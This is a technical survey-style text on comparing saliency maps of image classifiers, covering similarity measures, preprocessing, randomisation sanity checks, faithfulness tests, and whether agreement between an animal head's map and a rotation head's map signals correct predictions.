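Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k brightest cells that two maps have in common, from 0 to 1. It always selects k cells, even from an almost flat map. The result also depends on k. For example, if two maps have the same three brightest cells but share only one of their two brightest, the overlap is 1 for k = 3 and 0.5 for k = 2. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compares the heatmaps of a network and of a copy that stores its numbers less precisely. It selects the top 20% of pixels in each heatmap and computes the Jaccard index (IoU) of the two sets.

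The last column of the table gives the average score over every possible shuffle of the cells in one map.

| Measure | Value for this pair | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Pearson | 0.49 | 0 |
| Spearman | 0.35 | 0 |
| Jaccard, threshold at 25% of the maximum | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Jaccard, threshold at 30% | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Jaccard, threshold at 50% | 0.33 | 0.16 |
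| Jaccard, threshold at 75% | 0 | 0.11 |
| Overlap of top 3 cells | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Overlap of top 2 cells | 0.50 | 0.22 |

A cosine of 0.74 is less impressive once shuffled maps reach 0.50.

Changing the measure can also reverse which of two pairs of real maps agrees more. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) showed this in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* for another kind of saliency map, which predicts where people look. They compared a group's gaze map with two simple predictions: another viewer's gaze map and a blurry spot in the middle of the picture. The other viewer's map was the better match by Pearson correlation, at 0.53 against 0.38. The spot was the better match, at 0.45 against 0.38, by histogram intersection, which scales each map to a total of 1 and adds up the smaller value at every pixel.

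All these measures compare cells at the same position and ignore how far apart the bright regions are. If one map marks the left edge of the neck and the other the right edge, their overlap is zero, just as it would be if they marked opposite corners. The earth mover's distance accounts for this by finding the smallest total of brightness moved times distance that makes one map match the other, but Bylinskii and colleagues note that it takes a lot of computation.

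### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on how much an image has degraded. For a patch of map A and the same patch of map B it is

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)(2σ_AB + C₂) / ( (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂) )

where μ is the mean of a patch, σ² its variance and σ_AB the covariance of the two patches. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. The factors with C₁ compare brightness, and those with C₂ compare the patterns. Software usually slides a small window over the maps and averages the results. SSIM ranges from −1 to 1, with 1 for identical maps.

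Noise lowers SSIM regardless of what the network does. If two noisy patches are uncorrelated, σ_AB is zero and the pattern part shrinks to C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber et al., 2022) shows that uninformative random maps get some of the lowest scores. A low SSIM between the "giraffe" and rotation maps could therefore mean that the heads use different evidence or just that pixel gradients are noisy.

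Areas that are blank in both maps raise the SSIM score. Where both maps are zero, only the constants in the formula remain, so SSIM is exactly 1. Two clipped Grad-CAM maps that mark small, separate regions can therefore score highly, since both are zero across most of the image.

The constants also affect the score. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) give C₂ as 0.03 in *COSE*, a benchmark of saliency methods. Two uncorrelated patches that each have a variance of 0.01 then score 0.6 on the pattern part. They would score 0.04 if C₂ were 0.03 squared, a common default for maps scaled from 0 to 1.

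### Preprocessing can decide the result

Before comparing two maps, researchers usually resize them, smooth them or change how they treat negative values. Any of these steps can change the result more than the choice of measure does.

Resolution affects measured agreement because averaging neighbouring cells can create overlap. The rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) have a cosine of 0. After averaging each pair of neighbours, both become (0.5, 0), and the cosine is 1. Two maps from layers with different grids need a common resolution, and the coarser grid is the safer choice because enlarging the smaller map adds pixels without adding information.

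Blurring has a similar effect because it spreads two nearby bright spots until they overlap. But if the two maps are blurred by different amounts, some measures drop even when both mark the same place. In Bylinskii and colleagues' tests with artificial maps, histogram intersection reached its maximum only when the blur widths matched exactly.

SmoothGrad smooths a saliency map by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) proves that more noise lowers an upper bound on how much a map depends on the particular training data. But the paper's upper bound on the difference from the unsmoothed gradient grows in proportion to the noise level. Ye and Farnia illustrate this trade-off with maps of the same test image from networks trained on two separate parts of ImageNet. Smoothing made the two networks' maps more alike but could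 also make them differ considerably from the original gradients. Higher agreement after smoothing is therefore weak evidence that two heads use the same evidence. Ye and Farnia recommend staying close to the original gradient when the aim is to understand misclassifications.

How negative gradients are handled can turn disagreement between two maps into agreement. Suppose the gradients at two pixels are (1, 2) for the animal head and (1, −1) for the rotation head. Their dot product is −1 and the product of their lengths is √5 × √2 ≈ 3.16, so the cosine is −0.32. Clipping the negative value to zero gives (1, 2) and (1, 0), with a cosine of 0.45. Taking absolute values instead gives (1, 2) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.95.

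The same happens with real networks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. For integrated gradients on ImageNet photographs, the Spearman correlation of the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The correlation of the absolute values remained high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers.

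### Why raw agreement needs a baseline

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so maps of unrelated photographs often overlap. Bylinskii and colleagues measured this overlap for human gaze on 300 photographs. A photograph's gaze map had an average Pearson correlation of 0.20 with the gaze map of another photograph chosen at random, and 0.38 with a blurry central spot that didn't depend on the photograph. These figures do not transfer directly to a network's maps, but photographs of centred objects can produce the same kind of overlap in network maps as in gaze maps.

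Larger masks also overlap more by chance. If two masks each cover a share p of the image at random, their expected Jaccard index is roughly p/(2 − p), which is 0.05 for masks covering a tenth of the image and 0.33 for masks covering half. If a close-up giraffe produces large masks and is also easy to recognise, agreement would be higher on correct predictions simply because the animal takes up more of the image.

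Random noise is too weak a baseline to show whether two maps agree only because both are bright near the centre. When Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, Spearman correlation and SSIM both averaged less than 0.001 in absolute value. Almost any two maps with a bright region near the centre would score higher.

### Three controls

A better baseline pairs the "giraffe" map of one photograph with the rotation maps of many others. The average agreement of these mismatched pairs estimates how much overlap comes from central objects and the usual size of the marked regions. Each photograph needs its own baseline because a large central map overlaps with almost everything. Subtracting the same number from every photograph's agreement would not change their order, so the failure AUROC would stay the same.

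To test how much of the agreement comes from the shared layers, the researcher gives the rotation head random weights, leaves the rest of the network unchanged, and draws the rotation head's map again. The maps can still be similar because, as Binder and colleagues point out, no head can respond to a pixel that doesn't affect the shared layers' output. They kept the early layers of a VGG-16 network, randomised the rest, and drew maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the network layer by layer. Faces, hats and the outline of a fish still stood out, while grass and the surface of a lake stayed dark. If the trained rotation head's map matches the animal head's map no better than maps from random heads do, learning to predict rotation did not create the agreement.

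This control needs several random heads and the same preprocessing as the real comparison. If the head is linear and its random weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, every unclipped map is as likely as its negative. The signed cosine then averages zero over many heads, while the cosine of absolute values can remain high.

The agreement between two training runs on the same task shows how high a score is realistic. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of a small network on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, changing only the random choices made in training. Their accuracies ranged from 87.4% to 89.1%. For each image, the researchers divided the size of the average gradient map by the size of the variation between runs. Across their datasets, this signal-to-noise ratio averaged between 0.44 and 0.59,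 so the variation was larger than what the runs had in common. On a photograph of a golf ball, the regions marked by different runs barely overlapped.

If r is the ratio and the variation is independent from run to run, the expected cosine between maps from two runs is roughly r²/(1 + r²), or 0.16 to 0.26 here. A cosine of 0.25 between the "giraffe" and rotation maps could therefore be as high as the cosine between maps from two networks trained for the same task, even though it looks low. The estimate does not apply to Grad-CAM maps from the top layers, which varied less between runs.

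Two heads of one network have an advantage over two training runs in producing similar maps, because the heads share layers. A stricter comparison would freeze those layers and train two animal heads on them from different random starting weights. Their agreement would show how similar the maps are when both the task and the shared features are the same.

Woerl and colleagues also found no correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and the quality of the network's predictions. Maps that were stable across runs were not associated with better predictions, which is evidence by analogy against the per-image claim. But the finding concerns raw gradients for a single task, and maps for two tasks could behave differently.

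### COSE

COSE (consistency-sensitivity) is a 2023 benchmark that applies SSIM to maps from a single task. Daroya and colleagues wanted maps to stay the same when the prediction stays the same and to change when the prediction changes.

To measure consistency, they altered an image, for example by flipping it or changing its contrast, and kept the cases in which the network's prediction did not change. Consistency is the average SSIM between the original map and the new one, after reversing any flip, rotation or shift. Sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM over cases in which the prediction did change, either because of the altered image or because the map came from an earlier stage of training. COSE is their harmonic mean:

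COSE = 2 · consistency · sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

A map that never changes has a sensitivity of 0, and a map of pure noise has a consistency of about 0, so both get a COSE of about 0. If the average SSIM were s whether or not the prediction changed, COSE would be 2s(1 − s), which is at most 50%. A score above 50% therefore means that maps were on average more alike when the prediction stayed the same.

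The benchmark covered eight models, consisting of two convolutional networks and two transformers, each pre-trained in a supervised and a self-supervised version. The five datasets contained small photographs, everyday objects, birds, flowers and satellite images. Of the seven map methods, Grad-CAM had the highest COSE in 65% of the model-dataset combinations. BlurIG, a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image, had the highest in 22.5%.

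| Map method | Overall COSE |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.66% |
| BlurIG | 63.23% |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.33% |
| LIME | 60.11% |
| SmoothGrad | 57.94% |
| Guided IG | 54.73% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.59% |

Grad-CAM's lead is small and disappears on some datasets. For a ResNet50 network classifying 200 kinds of birds, Grad-CAM scored 44.01% and integrated gradients scored 60.05%. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM marks areas too large to show the small details that separate similar species.

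The sensitivity half is the most relevant to errors because it measures whether a map changes when the prediction does. In one of the paper's examples, a network correctly recognises a flamingo but calls an altered version of the photograph an ibis, and the Grad-CAM map highlights a different region. Sensitivity would be the same if the network had called the original an ibis and the altered version a flamingo. The change in the map shows that the network's answer changed, which the user can already see from the two labels, but it does not show which label is correct.

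## Whether a map shows what the network uses

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image and has no weights or training. On the giraffe photograph, it would outline the neck, the legs and the patches of the coat. A saliency method that depended mostly on the photograph and little on the network would draw much the same outline for the network's animal and rotation heads, so the two maps would agree regardless of the evidence each head used.

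Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from some popular saliency methods strikingly resemble the output of an edge detector, which does not use the network. They then designed two tests to find out which methods depend on the network at all.

### The randomisation tests

The first test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and recomputes the saliency map. A network with random weights cannot tell a bird from a lorry, so a map that stays the same cannot explain how the trained network recognised the bird. Adebayo and colleagues randomised an Inception v3 network, trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps from the output down to the first layer. They also randomised one layer at a time and tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

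In the second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of them right. It could only do this by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. If a method produces the same map for this network and for one trained on the true labels, the map does not show what connects the images to their labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed the first on every network and dataset because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers lost their trained weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also failed. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps with trained weights and with completely random ones. Its maps changed when the labels were random,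 but they still marked most of the digit, and a person might well have accepted them as an explanation. Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input had mixed results, since their maps kept the outline of the object but lost the pattern of positive and negative values.

The evidence that Grad-CAM passed is mixed. Adebayo and colleagues judged that its maps responded to the random weights, but on Inception v3 its SSIM scores stayed about as high as those of the two methods that failed. SSIM treats regions that are blank in both maps as identical, which may partly explain the high scores.

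A network with one layer shows where the edges come from. Suppose it slides a single 3×3 filter w over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1

where a is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. Across a uniform patch of sky, the pattern of ones and zeros is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At the outline of the neck the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it, even if w is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

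### What a failure means for two heads

If a method's map depends only on the photograph, the two heads get the same map for every image, so their agreement predicts failures no better than chance (AUROC 0.5).

A method can also depend on the weights in general and still produce the same map for every output. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) tested this by comparing the map for the true class with the map for a randomly chosen class. One group of methods gave almost identical maps, with an SSIM very close to 1, and also gave similar maps after the convolutional layers had lost their trained weights. For the other methods, SSIM lay between 0.4 and 0.8. An SSIM of 0.6 between the "giraffe" map and the rotation map would therefore be no higher than two arbitrary classes can reach.

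The methods that failed use modified rules for the backward pass. One of them, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, sends scores back only along positive contributions, so at each layer it multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Repeated multiplication of this kind pulls different starting points together. For example, let the matrix at every layer be

| | |
|---|---|
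| 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |

and let the animal head start from (1, 0) and the rotation head from (0, 1). The cosine between them is 0 at the start, 0.80 after one layer, 0.98 after two and 0.997 after three. By the time the scores reach the pixels, almost nothing remains of the difference between the heads. In real networks, *When Explanations Lie* measured how far random starting vectors converged in this way. The cosine reached at least 0.99 for every method except DeepLIFT and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

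### The objection that the task confounds the test

An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background. A correct map for a trained network marks the digit, but a random network may also respond mainly to the digit because the rest of the image is blank. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps in such a case cannot be used to judge the saliency method. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, raise the same problem.

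They describe the problem as confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns and also which images the researcher uses for the test, so it influences both the network and the map. Their remedy is to average the effect of training over several tasks t that could have produced the image x:

Λ(x) = Σₜ ( S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ) · P(t | x)

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps from trained and random networks using only natural tasks, such as identifying the digit in an image. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks in which a trained network should rely on a different part of the image.

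In the altered MNIST task, half of the images, chosen at random, are missing their bottom half, and a network learns to tell whether an image is complete. An intact 7 can appear in both this task and ordinary MNIST. For intact digits, Guided Backpropagation drew clearly different maps for this network and for one with random weights, so its maps can depend on the weights.

Two other tasks used images with more than one object. In the first, the researchers added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy. In the second, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples shown, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both marked the relevant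 object for the trained networks, while random networks produced visibly different maps.

The objection refutes the general conclusion that Guided Backpropagation cannot reflect what a network has learned, but not the principle behind the tests. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method is useless for explaining a network if its maps are independent of that network. They argue that passing the tests is too weak a requirement to separate good methods from bad ones. Their evidence for this is a set of example maps without similarity scores.

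For map agreement, the objection changes less. Photographs of giraffes usually have one main subject, like the images on which Guided Backpropagation failed. Whether the method or the photograph is to blame, a map that looks the same for a trained and a random network cannot show that two trained heads share evidence. The digit and shape networks are also an awkward case for the claim itself, since their maps marked different objects although both networks were nearly always right. (They were separate networks, so this is only an analogy to two heads.)

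#### Different images, different verdicts

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran the weight test on Inception v3 networks that detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) or pneumonia in chest X-rays. A saliency method passed if, after all the network's weights were randomised, its new maps were less similar to the originals than maps of two random X-rays were to each other.

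| Method | Adebayo and colleagues | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Plain gradient | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |

Only Grad-CAM passed in every case. Guided Backpropagation's pass is somewhat doubtful, because Arun and colleagues also measured how well its maps located pneumonia and found no significant difference between maps from the trained network and maps from a random one.

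XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image, produced the most similar maps for two separately trained networks, with an average SSIM of 0.64 for pneumothorax and 0.84 for pneumonia. But it failed the weight test on both datasets, so some of that similarity may come from the X-ray rather than from anything both networks had learned.

### When a changed map is worse

A large change under randomisation doesn't prove a map is good. Binder and colleagues compared the weight-randomisation test with an occlusion test, which covers the regions a map ranks highest and measures how far the network's score falls. They used the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images and replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation did poorly in the weight test but clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients in the occlusion test.

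Part of the explanation is that noisy maps change a lot for no good reason, and the other part is that a randomised network still computes much of what the trained one did. In a ResNet-34, skip connections carry signals around each block of layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer near the output, the logits remained strongly correlated with the old ones. The map barely changed, which was correct because the network's output was still similar.

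Strong features also tend to keep their influence when weights are random. Suppose one group of features is at least K times as strong as another group of the same size, and both feed into a neuron with random weights. The chance that the weak group outweighs a positive contribution from the strong one is at most 1/2 − arctan(K)/π, or about 3% for K = 10. Two heads on shared layers are therefore likely to draw on the same strong features, even if one has learned nothing. The random-head control measures this overlap.

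Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test with similar caution, randomising the last three layers of a VGG16 network only as a complementary check.

The occlusion result needs similar caution with two tasks, because covering the giraffe will probably lower both the "giraffe" logit and the "0 degrees" logit. A map that outlines the animal would then do well for both heads without showing how they differ. A stricter test would cover the regions marked for one head and measure both logits. If the heads use different evidence and the maps are faithful, each head's logit should fall more when its own regions are covered than when the other head's are.

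### An experiment with a known answer

Researchers rarely know which part of an image a network relies on. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, set up an experiment in which they had a good estimate. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. In one training set, the caption always named the object. In the others, random words replaced some or all of the captions.

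A test on pictures without captions showed what each network had learned to use, since a network that relied on the caption would do badly. All four networks relied more on the picture than the caption for cabs, but for cucumbers this varied with the share of random captions.

Fifty people recruited online then judged saliency maps from the two networks at the extremes, one trained with correct captions and one with random captions. For each class and each of two methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, participants saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They rated the more important of the two higher only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, the ratings either did not differ significantly or favored the wrong one. Participants were very confident about as often when they were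 wrong as when they were right.

In the cab maps, people rated the caption as more important than the picture for the network trained with correct captions, although that network relied more on the picture. For the network trained with random captions, which had no reason to use them, people saw no difference in importance between the two. The sharp edges of printed letters may have made the captions stand out in the maps. Kim and colleagues also found that whenever one of the two methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

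The experiment measured what people could read from the maps, so a computed score might still capture information they missed. But the results are a strong reason not to judge by eye whether a "giraffe" map and a rotation map show the same evidence. They are also a reason to repeat any comparison with a second saliency method.

### Faithfulness in networks with several tasks

Demetriou and colleagues tested whether pruning makes Grad-CAM maps less faithful in networks that perform several tasks at once. Pruning removes weights or whole channels to make a network smaller.

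Iterative removal of features tests how well a saliency map shows what the network uses. Software divides the image into small regions of similar colour, ranks them by their average value in the map, and removes them in that order, highest first. After each step, the test records how much of the network's output remains. The faithfulness score is the area above the resulting curve, averaged over many images. Suppose four equal regions contribute 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the "giraffe" logit. If the map ranks them correctly, the logit falls to 40%, 20%, 10% and 0% of its original value, and the area above the curve is 0.7. The reverse order gives 0.3, and random orders average 0.5.

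The networks handled street scenes from Cityscapes and indoor scenes from NYUv2. Each combination of network and pruning method covered two or three of the tasks.

| Network and pruning method | Dataset | Tasks | Highest share of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab, DiSparse (single weights) | NYUv2 | Segmentation, surface direction | 90% |
| SegNet, Network Slimming (channels) | Cityscapes | Segmentation, depth | 90% |
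| SegNet, HRank (filters) | NYUv2 | Segmentation, surface direction, depth | 93.75% |

For depth, faithfulness remained stable until about 75% of the weights were pruned. For surface direction, pruning had little effect up to 90%. For segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, the scores were largely stable but fell at around 90% when the method removed whole channels or filters. DeepLab's maps for surface direction were considerably more faithful than SegNet's, and its predictions were better. But the network, pruning method and sometimes the dataset changed together, so the cause of such differences is uncertain.

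The scores also can't be used to rank the tasks, because the change in output is measured differently for each one. Segmentation uses the average logit of a class, depth uses relative error, and surface direction uses cosine similarity. In the plots, scores reach about 50 for segmentation and only about 20 for the other two tasks, but that gap could come from the measures alone.

Demetriou and colleagues compared pruned networks with unpruned ones but did not include a random ranking of regions as a baseline. The stable scores therefore show that moderate pruning does little damage to the maps' faithfulness, but not how faithful they were before pruning. The researchers also scored each task's map only against that task's own output, so the study directly tests the maps for individual tasks but not whether two tasks use the same evidence. If one head's maps are less faithful than the other's,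 the two maps may differ simply because one is wrong.

### Training changes the maps

Even with the same saliency method, the way a network learned affects its maps. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, explain why with a single-layer model, f(x) = H(wᵀx). Its gradient map is H′(wᵀx)·w, and for two nearby images the maps differ by at most

sup |H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

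where H″ measures how sharply the function H bends. Training that produces smoother functions and smaller weights should therefore give more stable maps.

They compared normal training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered slightly to cause mistakes. A third version added a smoothing step after an early layer, which blurred each channel, used learned weights to mix the blurred channels and added the result to the original channels. The table gives their results for plain gradient maps. The Gini index is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the map's total. Output instability measures how much a map changes relative to a change in the logits. The faithfulness test removes the pixels that the map marks.

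| Dataset and measure | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, output instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, faithfulness | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette, Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette, output instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
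| ImageNette, faithfulness | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser. In a separate test, it also made them more stable when the researchers added noise to the image. But it made the maps less stable relative to the logits. Smoothing reversed at least about half of that loss of stability on ImageNette and Fashion MNIST, but almost none of it on CIFAR-10.

Training can make a network's maps sparser, and sparser maps overlap less by chance, so raw agreement scores from differently trained networks are not comparable. The map measurements covered only images that all three networks classified correctly, so they cannot show whether cleaner maps help to find mistakes.

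People nevertheless trusted a network's classification more when its map was cleaner. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision whether a map made them trust the classification. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose from 2.02 for normal training to 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. The images came from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the networks with cleaner maps were about ten percentage points less accurate.

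### Methods fit for comparing tasks

Grad-CAM is the best-supported choice. It passed the weight test on photographs and on both sets of X-rays, it can separate two classes in one picture, and at least some removal tests in multi-task networks support it. If the heads have their own layers after the split, the maps should come from those layers, since maps from a shared layer overlap for the reasons Binder and colleagues give. SSIM is a poor way to compare the maps.

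Plain gradients are a reasonable second method if the researcher keeps their signs. They usually depend on the weights, but they are so noisy that low agreement between two heads means little. Integrated gradients and gradient times input also need their signs to be usable.

Guided Backpropagation and propagation rules that follow only positive contributions are unsuitable for this purpose. They may mark pixels that matter to the network, but they can produce nearly the same map for any output, in which case agreement between two tasks is almost guaranteed. Guided Grad-CAM can separate outputs because one of its two factors is a Grad-CAM map, but Grad-CAM alone is safer. Guided Grad-CAM gets its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation, so the heads' maps tend to show the same edges wherever their Grad-CAM maps overlap.

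## Why maps can agree on a wrong prediction and differ on a right one

Two faithful saliency maps of a photograph show whether the head that predicts the animal and the head that predicts the rotation used the same parts of it. The animal prediction can be right or wrong whether or not the maps agree.

### Four combinations

| Maps | Prediction | Photograph and answer | What the heads used |
|---|---|---|---|
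| Agree | Right | A giraffe in a zoo yard, "giraffe" | Both used the head and neck |
| Agree | Wrong | An ostrich on savanna, "giraffe" | Both used the landscape |
| Differ | Right | A football in front of a goal, "football" | The main head used the ball, the rotation head the goalposts |
| Differ | Wrong | A husky in snow, "wolf" | The main head used the snow, the rotation head the dog's legs |

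The claim relies on cases like the giraffe. Its neck identifies the species and, because it points upwards, also shows the angle of the picture.

In the ostrich example, both heads use the savanna, which is sound evidence for the angle but a shortcut for the species. The maps can also agree when the prediction is wrong but neither head uses a shortcut. For example, both heads may use a giraffe's coat and legs, and the animal head may still predict "leopard".

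A football looks much the same at every angle, so a rotation head that relied on the ball could only guess. For the classification and rotation heads to both work well on a photo of a football, they have to use different parts of the image. The same is true of plates, starfish and flowers seen from above. Agreement for such classes should be low however well the network recognises them, so ranking images by agreement would partly sort them by whether their subject looks different when rotated.

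The differing maps expose the misclassification of the husky as a wolf, but partly by luck. The rotation head could have used the line where the snow meets the trees, and the maps would then have agreed despite the error. And if the animal had been a wolf, the same two maps would have differed even though the prediction was correct.

### What agreement would be worth

How useful agreement is depends on how common each combination is. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of images, and its maps agree on 80% of the correct predictions and 50% of the wrong ones. These numbers are invented. For 1,000 images they give:

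| | Maps agree | Maps differ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 770 | 230 | 1,000 |
| Share correct | 93.5% | 78.3% | 90% |

Odds give the same result. Before looking at the maps, the odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1. Agreement is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as common among correct predictions as among wrong ones, so it raises the odds to 14.4 to 1. Disagreement is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as common among correct predictions, so it lowers the odds to 3.6 to 1.

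The per-image claim is true of this classifier, but nearly four in five predictions with differing maps are still correct. A user who checked all 230 of these predictions by hand would find half of the errors. The failure AUROC is 0.65. When maps differ, an error is more likely than a correct answer only if differing maps are more than nine times as common among wrong predictions as among correct ones. This requires the maps to differ on fewer than about 11% of correct predictions, which is hard to achieve in a dataset with many footballs and plates.

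Shared shortcuts and misclassified objects both make maps agree more often on wrong predictions. If the share of wrong predictions with agreeing maps rose from 50% to 90% in this example, predictions with agreeing maps would be less likely to be right (88.9%) than those with differing maps (94.7%).

A distribution shift can cause such a reversal. Suppose a network classifies half of its animal images by the landscape, which the rotation head also uses, and the other half by the coat, which the rotation head ignores. On familiar photographs, the landscape gives the right answer 95% of the time and the coat 90%. Agreement is then weak evidence that a prediction is correct, with a failure AUROC of 0.59. On zoo photographs, the landscape is right only 40% of the time and the coat still 90%, so the failure AUROC falls to 0.23. The heads use the same regions as before, but a user who trusted agreement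 would now accept the least accurate predictions first.

### When overlap is a sign of bias

*Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the maps of two tasks and interprets overlap in the opposite way. It studies CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "blond hair", "eyeglasses" and "male". If the map for "blond hair" resembles the map for "male", it treats this as a sign that the network judges hair colour partly from features of gender.

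Their measure first divides each map by its total, so that its values add up to 1. With m₁ and m₂ for the resulting values of a cell in the two maps, the score is

B = Σ m₁m₂ / Σ ( (m₁ + m₂)/2 )²

where both sums run over all cells. It is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no overlap, and it needs no threshold. If the two maps have the same sum of squares after the division, B equals 2c/(1 + c), where c is their cosine similarity, so it is higher than the cosine for any partial overlap. The three-by-three "giraffe" and rotation maps, with a cosine of 0.74, score 0.85. Shuffling the cells of one map still leaves an average of about 0.65, so a score that looks high may not mean much.

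Serianni and colleagues use the formula to compute two scores, each averaged over many images. The mask score compares a Grad-CAM map with a hand-drawn region, such as the outline of the hair, and the heatmap score compares the Grad-CAM maps of two attributes. Each attribute has a single logit, which is positive for "yes" and negative for "no". Serianni and colleagues differentiate the logit's absolute value so that the map shows the evidence for whichever answer the network chose.

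Serianni and colleagues first checked the mask score on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained 20 networks at each of several levels of bias, from backgrounds that matched the bird half of the time to backgrounds that always matched. As the bias increased, the score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell from 0.81 to 0.21. They describe the two declines as almost exactly proportional, but the score fell by 42% and accuracy by 74%.

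On CelebA, the scores comparing each attribute's heatmap with the one for "male" ranged from 0.63 for black hair to 0.94 for lipstick. The table shows the absolute value of the correlation between the network's predictions for "male" and for the other attribute.

| Attribute | Correlation with "male" | Heatmap score |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Moustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |
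| Blond hair | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Wavy hair | 0.38 | 0.65 |

The network detected lipstick from the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth, nearly the same pattern as for "male", but its worst-group accuracy was still fairly high. Across 17 attributes with a matching face region, the mask score had no strong correlation with worst-group accuracy and none with average precision, which measures how well a network ranks images with an attribute above those without it.

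The moustache result is the most relevant to correctness. For faces labelled "not male", the maps for "moustache" and "male" had an agreement score of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for men with a moustache and 0.82 for men without one. Serianni and colleagues conclude that the network relied heavily on gender when the face was not male. Almost nobody with that label has a moustache, so the maps agreed most where using gender as a shortcut nearly always gave the correct answer, "no moustache".

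Maps can also overlap without bias or shared evidence, as they do for eyeglasses. The score for eyeglasses is 0.86, which is surprisingly high for such a weak correlation. To find out why, the researchers trained separate networks to predict "male" only from faces with glasses or only from faces without them. When glasses covered the eyes, the networks used mainly the mouth. The original network had apparently used the same part of the face for two different features, the glasses and the eyes behind them. The score could not reflect this difference because a map records only location.

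Blond and wavy hair have similar correlations with "male" but different scores. When the researchers changed the correlation in the training images, the score for wavy hair changed with it, while the score for blond hair hardly moved. They suspect an unlabelled feature linked to both blond hair and gender. Alternatively, the wavy-hair labels may be inconsistent, which would make those maps less useful.

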